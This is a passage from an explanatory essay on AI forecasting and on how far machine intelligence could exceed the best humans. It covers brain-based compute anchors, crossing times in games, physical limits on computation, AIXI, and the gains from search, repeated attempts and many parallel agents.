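Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest, so the brain does not provide one obvious yardstick. After adding forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, she estimated a median date of about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance of such an AI before 2030.

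Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue he published in 2021. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but he thought they knew too little about how much a mind requires, almost nothing, to make a reliable forecast.

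He also argued that a well-designed mind could use fewer operations than a brain. A fast processor can imitate 1,000 slow parts working at once by doing 1,000 steps in a row, but 1,000 slow parts can't generally imitate a long chain of steps. A spreadsheet program might need a billion processors if each could take only 100 steps a second, but spreadsheets don't inherently need that much computation. Precise hardware can likewise imitate noisy hardware more easily than the reverse. He added that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation, and he expected its relatively recent software for general thinking to be inefficient too.

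These arguments make it likely that the brain's figure is higher than the minimum. They don't show how much higher, or how soon engineers will find a better design. Somebody could accept all of them and still use the brain as a rough guide to what would be enough. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the method on similar grounds in a post on his blog Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

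Six years of progress allow a comparison with the anchors. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, the computation available for training has grown about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would take

$$10^{23} \times 3.6^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

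which is about a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor. But Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. With both kinds of growth, the yearly multiple is 10.7:

$$10^{23} \times 10.7^{6} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

Measured this way, a 2026 model has about 15 times the computation in the lifetime anchor, but only about 1/700 of that in the short-horizon anchor and 1/200,000 of that in the medium-horizon anchor. These figures are extrapolated from a trend rather than measured from a particular model, so they could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, models apparently far below most of the anchors have proved theorems that no person had proved. This fits Yudkowsky's view that some kinds of thinking need much less computation than a brain-based estimate suggests, but it doesn't refute Cotra, who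 was asking about AI that could transform the whole economy.

Most forecasters now expect AGI well before Cotra's date. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast is about twenty years too late, mostly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of programs that classify images, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a later version of the model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

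A forecast anchored on the brain underestimated the speed of progress, but mostly for a reason unrelated to the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten, using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly have changed the result. Yudkowsky still deserves some credit, because faster progress in algorithms changes how much computing power a mind requires, which he said nobody knew.

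None of these estimates sets an upper limit on machine intelligence. Moravec and Cotra estimated the computation needed to reach roughly human ability or to transform the economy, and a developer who can afford that much can later afford more. A reader who treats the brain's figure as a limit on progress is adding an assumption that neither forecast makes.

### Forecasts that came too late and too early

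In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. According to the institute's 2025 review, the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance on average and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

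Both groups were badly surprised, though the people who knew more about AI were surprised somewhat less. A single question can't show that they were thinking of machines as human. They may instead have expected slower growth in computing power, or inferred too much from the failures of the models they had tried.

Experts have also greatly overestimated machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists ten years later. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a program can read them as well as a radiologist does without replacing the radiologist.

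Patel supplied a clearer example of judging a machine by human standards. In 2023 he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI, given how hard the problems are. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark, and when they spoke again in 2026, Patel conceded that he had been right. Patel had made the same inference as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, who took success at something hard for people as a sign of high general ability. Even so, he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to the podcast The Long Game.

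Sanderson explained why the medal meant less than it seemed to. The Olympiad uses four kinds of problem, and both students and machines can train for many of the problems. By 2024 an AI could solve a geometry problem in 19 seconds by what he called brute force, but it struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where problems are more like puzzles. That year's exam had two combinatorics problems, and Sanderson thinks the AI would have won gold if there had been more geometry instead. The machine's abilities were uneven even within one school contest, in a way that a human medallist's probably would not be.

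Judging machines by what humans find difficult could therefore have misled people in two ways. Because Olympiad problems are very hard for humans, a machine's success seemed unlikely in 2022 and, once it happened, seemed more important than it was. Forecasters who had ignored human difficulty might have expected the medal sooner and concluded less from it.

A wrong date is also little evidence of how capable machines could eventually become. Simon was wrong about 1985, but his mistake is no evidence that machines will never do all human work. The superforecasters were wrong about 2025, but someone can expect slow progress and still believe that machines will eventually be far more capable than the best human. To estimate how far machines could surpass people, one has to look at how far they have done so in tasks where they are already better.

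## How much room is there above the best humans?

Yudkowsky's longer scale puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. If he is right, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top. But records of machines crossing that range suggest it is wide, at least on the tasks where anyone has measured it. How far the scale continues above the best humans is harder to establish, and depends partly on physics and partly on the choice of scale.

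### The width of the human range

People differ enormously at tasks they care about, according to *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that a laboratory's top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as its least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. All these people were good enough to work or compete in their field, so the whole population must differ even more.

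AI Impacts acknowledges that learning, qualities such as persistence, or several unrelated skills could explain much of this. It claims only that the human range covers a large share of the distance from zero to the best human, and it makes no claim about how much room lies above the best humans.

The time machines take to cross the human range is another measure of its width, since a steadily improving machine should cross a narrow range quickly. In chess, the crossing took about 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start to 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human had then achieved, Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match can't show which player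 has the higher rating. The 800 Elo figure comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, so the start date is rough.

AI also took decades to go from beginner to expert level in other games. Katja Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and that AlphaGo beat the best human player in 2017. AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, or checkers, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). It took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020).

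Outside games, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level but took about ten years to reach it (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, 2018).

Programs moved through the human range much faster at naming the objects in photographs. In the ImageNet test, a player gets five guesses at what a picture contains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes five untrained people who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The better of two people who had studied the categories got 94.9% right. The best program got 84.7% right in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015, so it went from untrained to trained human level in three years. But these programs had not surpassed people at seeing in general. Eleven years later, visual perception still caused most of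 the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in leading models.

AI also moved quickly through the human range in mathematics. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the start of 2023, scored 82% on Dreyfuss and Raux's school test, beating the average person. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, though they spent up to three days on some problems, while pupils get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, enough for gold. By late 2026 AI had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Genewein and colleagues also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs.

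The whole climb took less than four years. A calendar makes the contrast with chess look larger than it is, though, because computing power now grows much faster. The yearly growth of 1.5 times in computation per dollar that Genewein and colleagues report goes back six decades. Over the 49 years that chess took, it makes

$$1.5^{49} \approx 4 \times 10^{8}$$

or between eight and nine tenfold increases. With bigger budgets and better algorithms included, computing power has lately grown about tenfold a year, so mathematics took three or four such increases. The figure for chess would be higher still on that basis. Measured this way the human range in mathematics is still narrower than in chess, but it is not tiny.

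Performance in these games also depends on both talent and practice. A beginner rated 800 Elo may have as good a brain as a grandmaster but never have studied the game. The human range would be narrower if we compared only people who had trained as hard as they could, though nobody has measured how much narrower. The crossing times are therefore good evidence about how long a machine may take to go from useful to unbeatable, but weaker evidence about how much human brains differ.

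### How similar brains can perform differently

Yudkowsky inferred a narrow range of human intelligence from the nearly identical design of human brains. Grace (2015) rejects this inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* with a story about a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look the same, but some can do several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. An onlooker building a car at home might wrongly conclude that once it can keep up with the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest. Somebody could repair a broken rocket car in an afternoon, but engineers took about two centuries to get from the first crude car to a rocket car.

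The cleverest people may have the same brain design as everyone else in better working order. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them gradually, which leaves a spread of abilities in the population. This would happen whether the underlying design was easy or almost impossible to improve, so an engineer can learn very little from the spread about how hard it is to build something better.

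Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living humans. A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the most important part, electrical activity. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains that look alike can differ in ways that matter. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* calls Grace's evidence "overall very convincing", though its writer had used the narrow-range argument in an earlier introduction to the subject, *Superintelligence FAQ*.

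Her argument also weakens the hope that engineers could easily surpass John von Neumann by making larger changes to a brain. If he was exceptional only because he had fewer harmful mutations than other people, his ability shows what the human design can do when nearly everything works, but not that the design is easy to extend. Still, probably no one has a brain entirely free of such mutations, so even the human design likely leaves some room above the best person who has ever lived.

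### Above the world champion

Chess has the best records of what happens after a machine passes the human champion. AI Impacts puts the average player at 1,500 Elo. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, and the best program in July 2020 was rated 3,558. Carlsen's peak was 1,382 points above the average player, and the program was 676 points above Carlsen's peak. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a strong club player at 1,800, which is still 1,082 points below Carlsen's peak.

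By the Elo formula, Carlsen should score about 99.96 points in 100 games against the average player, and the program should score about 98 in 100 games against Carlsen. The second figure is approximate because the program's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's separate list. AI Impacts also suspects that computers have helped raise Carlsen's rating, since top players learn from them.

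Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that comparing the room above and below the chess champion depends on the scale. Most of the room seems to lie below the champion in Elo ratings, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which Ord calls strength. A player with ten times another's strength has ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 400 Elo points. A hundredfold advantage in strength gives a lead of 800 points. The table converts the three ratings back into strength.

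| Player | Elo rating | Strength (average player = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1,500 | 1 |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2014 | 2,882 | about 2,850 |
| Best program, July 2020 | 3,558 | about 140,000 |

On the Elo scale, the gap between the average player and Carlsen is twice the gap between Carlsen and the program. On the strength scale, the second gap is 48 times the first. Both scales predict the same results. Elo is more natural for someone who thinks of improvement as a series of steps, each of which beats the last by the same margin, but nothing about chess requires that choice. For the same reason, Ord says, one can describe progress in computer chess as roughly linear or as exponential.

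Neither scale shows how far the best program is from perfect play, because ratings come only from results against other players. Suppose that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, as most experts expect. A perfect player meets a program that makes a losing mistake in two games out of 100, wins those and draws the other 98. Its score is 0.51 a game, so its lead is

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.51}{0.49} \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

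A perfect player could be seven rating points above the program. The perfect player's lead could be much larger against players who make more mistakes, so no single rating represents perfection. AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to chess performance, and chess programs had kept improving for 14 years after passing humans.

Draughts has a known limit. Machines became better than any human in 1994, and 13 years later a program became unbeatable (Geller 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*, Nature). AI Impacts points out that even an unbeatable program may have room to improve. It could still learn to win more often against weak opponents, perhaps by choosing positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

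The same problem affects exams. A system that answers 99% of questions correctly can gain at most one more percentage point. Ord observes that the average time between failures has no such limit, and would become infinite if the system stopped making mistakes. Even then, the system would be perfect only at that kind of question. A different system might solve far harder questions, or solve the same ones with much less computation.

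Games may also be a misleading guide to the rest of the world because they are so simple. The engineer Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, notes that a tiny program can predict everything that happens on a Go board. A small, fast neural network is ideal for such a game, while most of a human brain's capacity goes unused. He attributes the machines' lead in Go partly to playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime. In a field such as biology, which is much more complicated and where practice is slow, there may be more left to discover, but the machines' methods may work less well.

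### The energy of a thought

Physics sets limits that apply to any mind. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat. The amount is the temperature *T* multiplied by Boltzmann's constant *k* and by the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero,

$$kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

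A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. At that rate, the brain uses enough energy per signal to erase between 7 million and 700 million bits.

Some physicists think the brain is a very wasteful computer. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is near the limit.

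Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's limit to estimate the brain's computation might be like using the world's population to estimate the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The result is a valid upper bound, but it could be far too high. Kaplan still found the limit useful for responding to people who think the brain might be doing almost any amount of computation.

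Cannell disagrees about the waste, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard because a working computer has to do much more than erase bits. His case has three main parts, which he states in electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy equal to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 eV.

A switch needs more energy to work more reliably. One that uses only 0.02 eV is useless because heat makes it go wrong about half the time. Lowering the error rate to 1% takes 0.1 eV, and a dependable switch takes about 1 eV.

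Brains and computer chips both consist mostly of wiring, and signals lose energy along its whole length. Cannell calculates that sending reliable signals along all the brain's wiring would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

His third point is that a synapse does more than pass on a 0 or a 1. It weakens or strengthens a signal by a variable amount, which Cannell compares to multiplying two numbers. To do this with the precision of an 8-bit number, a synapse would have to move about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each. For 10¹⁴ signals a second, the power is

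$$10^{14} \times 10^{5} \times 1.6 \times 10^{-20} \approx 0.16 \text{ watts}$$

and for 10¹⁵ signals it is ten times as much. Cannell estimates that the brain spends about 10 watts on computing, so he concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit for a device of its size. Yudkowsky's figure was half a million. A machine that much better, Cannell calculates, would have only about 1 eV for each signal across a synapse, which is what a single dependable switch needs.

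The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these are facts about how engineers and evolution build things, not laws of physics. A computer could recover most of the energy in a bit instead of losing it all as heat. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine also doesn't have to multiply using large numbers of charged particles. Digital circuits could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, whereas Cannell's method takes thousands of eV.

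Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and he agreed that he should always say so. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can build reversible computers, which would avoid that loss. Michael Frank, who studies them, estimates in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that research on them has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. He also says that the extra parts they need can use up some of the energy they save. Because so little work has been done, the lack of a practical design is weak evidence that none is possible.

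If Cannell is right about conventional machines, his limit applies to how much thinking a machine can do with each joule, but a machine can use more joules than a brain does. He estimates that hardware as efficient as a brain would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times as fast, and would produce heat about as densely as a modern graphics chip. A one-gigawatt site could power 100,000 minds running at that speed. Nobody has built such hardware, but even the more pessimistic side of this dispute doesn't put the limit near one human mind.

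When a commenter accused Cannell of claiming that AI can't become extremely superhuman because people are already near the maximum, he replied that he certainly doesn't believe that. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable within days by rewriting its own software. When someone else suggested that it could use more chips, he answered that factories can't increase production that quickly. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at less than a million. Three years later, Meta's Prometheus site alone had computing capacity equivalent to 760,000 H100s. Cannell may well be right about what can happen within days, but computing capacity has grown enormously over a few years.

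Biological brains seem to be close to some of their limits. Scientific American reports calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on how thin axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, can get. The tiny valves that produce an electrical pulse sometimes open at random, so an axon needs many of them to keep a few random openings from setting off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Making axons thicker is inefficient, because doubling the width doubles the energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster.

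Laughlin expects these trade-offs to bring diminishing returns but doubts that they set a hard limit. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. This suggests that evolution has little left to improve in circuits made of neurons. Evolution has to work with the parts it has, which the biologist Heinrich Reichert compares to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. An engineer can start again with materials other than neurons.

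The ultimate physical limits are so remote that they hardly matter here. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy, and Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation. Bremermann's limit for one kilogram of matter is the energy in that kilogram divided by Planck's constant:

$$\frac{mc^2}{h} = \frac{1 \times (3 \times 10^{8})^2}{6.6 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{50} \text{ bits per second}$$

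Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to this limit. The limit rules out infinite speed, but we can't infer from it whether the practical maximum is ten times or a trillion times what a brain can do.

### A formal maximum

A limit on computation is still not a limit on intelligence, since a better program can do more with the same hardware. The Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, defines the top of the scale without mentioning hardware at all. In their terms an agent, written π, is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards. An environment, written μ, is a world together with a rule for giving out rewards, so chess is one environment and running a hospital is another. The agent's score is

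$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in one of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Although simpler environments count more, an agent still needs to do well in a huge variety of environments to score near the maximum.

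Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It uses Solomonoff induction, the ideal learning method that Towell mentions, to predict what will happen, and then chooses the action with the greatest expected long-run reward. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because an unfamiliar action that is likely to teach it something useful has a high expected reward.

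AIXI is best on average, but Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised program may do better on a particular test. For example, a Go program would beat an AIXI that was still learning the rules.

No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider every possible program, including those that never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Programmers can only approximate it, for example by leaving out programs above a certain length and stopping those that take too long. Genewein and colleagues say that some of these approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. On the Legg–Hutter score, then, intelligence is a continuum extending up to AIXI.

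The proof doesn't show how much computation each step takes. The crudest approximation tries every program up to a certain length. As in the search for proofs by trying every string, each extra bit doubles the work, so ten times the computing power lets the machine try programs only about 3.3 bits longer. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, ten years would add 33 bits. And since the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, the environments that the machine newly learned to handle would count for less and less.

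Better methods exist, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text may roughly approximate this ideal. If so, progress could continue a long way with methods like today's. They call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

The score has another weakness as a measure of the room above the best humans, because it averages over every computable world, and most of those have nothing to do with what people care about. A machine might score much higher than a person by mastering strange artificial worlds and still be only slightly better at medicine. Genewein and colleagues mention possibly restricting the list to tasks of present or future human interest, but someone would then have to choose the tasks.

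*K* also depends on which programming language is used. The choice makes little difference for very long programs but can change the ranking of short ones. No one has calculated a person's score, so the formula can't settle whether people are already close to the best possible learner, as Chollet believes.

### Which limit comes first

Ord distinguishes several limits that could stop AI from improving, and much of the disagreement about room above humans comes from treating them as one. One is the limit of intelligence itself, which AIXI represents. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game from a bad enough starting position.

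Limited resources may set a lower ceiling. The best mind that could be built around a single star might be less intelligent than one with the resources of a galaxy, and reaching the other stars in our galaxy, about 200 billion of them, would take a very long time. Even this lower ceiling leaves an enormous gap between a 20-watt brain and a machine that uses a star.

Particular technologies have even lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than another program on the same chip. Cannell's calculation concerns the limits of conventional computers, and Laughlin's concerns those of neurons. When a technology has nearly reached its limit, further progress needs more resources or a different technology. Laughlin's result is therefore a reason to doubt that evolution could make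 brains much better, but not a reason to expect machines to stop at the same level.

AI progress could also stop before any technology reaches its limit. Ord gives the example of training data, which may leave out knowledge that people have never put into words. A system could then be extremely intelligent in general and still lack certain skills.

Much recent progress has come from training models on problems where a computer can check the answer, which may help explain why they improved so quickly at mathematics. Ord points out that performance may level off in fields without such a check, even with unlimited computing power. A machine that learned most of what it knows about such a field from people might end up near the human level there, while continuing to improve in fields where it can check its own work.

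## Can speed, memory or numbers replace better thinking?

A machine whose thinking is no better than ours could still think faster, remember more and run as thousands of copies. Deutsch believes that machines could differ from people only in speed and memory, while Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would get far, however much extra time it had. Studies of people, game programs and language models give some idea of how much can be gained from more of the same thinking.

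### Speed, memory and brain size in people

People who are faster at simple tasks tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies that timed people on such tasks, such as pressing a button when a light came on. The average correlation between speed and test scores was 0.24. People who are one standard deviation faster than average should therefore score about 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, above average.

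*Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations* (Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. The most extreme ways of analysing the data gave 0.10 and 0.37.

Working memory is more closely related to intelligence. In *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) reported correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning in United States Air Force recruits. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, later combined 86 samples and found a much lower average of about 0.48. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. In some working-memory tests, people do sums while remembering words, so these tests also measure reasoning.

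Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and speed or memory would not show that intelligence consists of either. If 1,000 laptops ran the same chess program on processors of different speeds, the faster ones would win, and a researcher who studied only these laptops might conclude that chess skill depends only on speed. Yet a better program on the slowest laptop could beat them all. Human brains share one basic design, so comparing people reveals little about what a different design could do.

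Weak correlations don't show that speed is unimportant, either. Most people's reaction times differ by a factor of two or three at most, and nobody has tested a person who thinks 10,000 times faster. The same goes for memory, since no one can hold a thousand items in mind.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Grace suggested that harmful mutations account for much of the difference between people, and such mutations could make a brain both slower and worse at reasoning. Experiments that try to increase working memory test causation more directly. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) found that practice raised scores on memory tests but had no convincing effect on reasoning. However, the practice may only have taught people how to do the tests, without increasing their working memory.

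### Searching and knowing where to look

With a computer, one can change the speed and leave the program alone. Chess shows how little this can achieve. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility must look at 35 positions to see one half-move ahead (one player's turn), 35² to see two, and so on. If the computer becomes a million times faster, the number of extra half-moves it can examine is

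$$\frac{\log 10^{6}}{\log 35} \approx 3.9$$

That is about two more moves by each player. In Go, which has about 250 legal moves a turn, the same speed-up adds only 2.5 half-moves.

A better method gets more out of the same machine. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the final choice. For example, once a program sees that a move loses the queen, it doesn't have to work out the other ways the move could go wrong. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions it has to examine to about the square root of the original number, so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

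Skilled players also know which moves deserve attention. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned this by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search then followed those moves further, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) measured the network's strength with and without the search.

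| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, with no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds a move | 5,185 |

The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network without search should score about one point in every 200,000 games against the complete program. This gain came from extra computation, with no further training of the network.

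But the search depended on the network to guide it. Before the network was trained, the same search played more or less at random. In the original AlphaGo project, good judgment without search also beat extensive search with poor judgment. A trained network that did no searching won 85% of its games against Pachi, an older program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

AlphaGo Zero also used search to improve its judgment. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, and training adjusted the network to suggest those moves from the start, so later searches began with better suggestions. This process produced a stronger player, whereas the same computing power would have allowed an exhaustive search of only a few half-moves.

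In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can substitute for search in the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Within limits, then, a developer could reach the same strength with more training or more search.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

With more test-time compute, a language model can reason for longer or try again. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to finish. Its score on a difficult school mathematics exam rose from 50% to 57%. The improvement levelled off after about six additions, and forcing the model to continue too often could make it repeat itself. Vinge's dog may be similarly limited, because having more time would not give it new thoughts.

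Repeated attempts are easier to describe mathematically. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts give only a 0.01% chance. If the model cannot produce the answer, more attempts will not help.

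Real problems differ in difficulty, which slows the overall improvement from repeated attempts, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains. On any single problem that a model can solve, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set, the early attempts solve the easy problems, and the remaining failures come increasingly from problems where success is extremely rare. The average failure rate therefore falls much more slowly, and each further gain tends to need several times as many attempts as the last.

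Some apparent improvements in thinking may reduce the number of attempts a model needs without giving it new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with answers that a computer could check. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given many attempts. In those experiments, training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce occasionally. This may not be true of all training, and the models were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

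Making many attempts helps only if a person or program can pick out a good one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 are correct, and the checker accepts those along with about 500 wrong ones. Only about 2% of the accepted answers are correct. Making a million attempts would not change that percentage.

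A better model would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the model were right once in ten attempts, about 69% of the answers that the same checker accepted would be correct. With a perfect checker, every accepted answer would be correct. The quality of the checker is a major reason why repeated attempts work so well in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, and less well in fields where judging an answer is nearly as hard as writing it.

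Taking the most common answer from many attempts is a simple alternative to using a checker. It works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, but fails when most attempts share a misunderstanding. Copies of one model are especially likely to share misunderstandings because they learned from the same data in the same way.

### Thousands of agents

More agents help most when a project can be split among them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The finished system runs on a laptop and has its own installer, login screen, and drivers for the disk,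 keyboard and network.

Software suits this approach because different agents can write the keyboard driver and the login screen, and the agents can run each part to see if it works. Work that must happen in order benefits much less. Suppose that a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the last, and that the remaining nine tenths divide perfectly. With 1,000 agents the project goes faster by a factor of

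$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1000} \approx 9.9$$

A million agents could not raise this above ten. Faster agents would help with steps that must happen in order, so speed and numbers are not interchangeable.

The more famous cases come from mathematics, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI used thousands of agents for its September 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude's help, followed in November 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes proof among the achievements that still take a lot of money and computing power.

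Knowing how many agents worked on a problem isn't enough to tell how much using many of them helped. Companies could already run thousands of copies of their models in 2023, and those copies did not settle famous open problems. Better models were therefore probably necessary, though a single copy of the new model might not have been enough. To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more copies, researchers would have to give the same problem to one copy of the new model, with as much total computation as the thousands had, and to thousands of copies of an older model. They would also have to keep the human help the same, because it matters which problem people choose and which ideas they try first.

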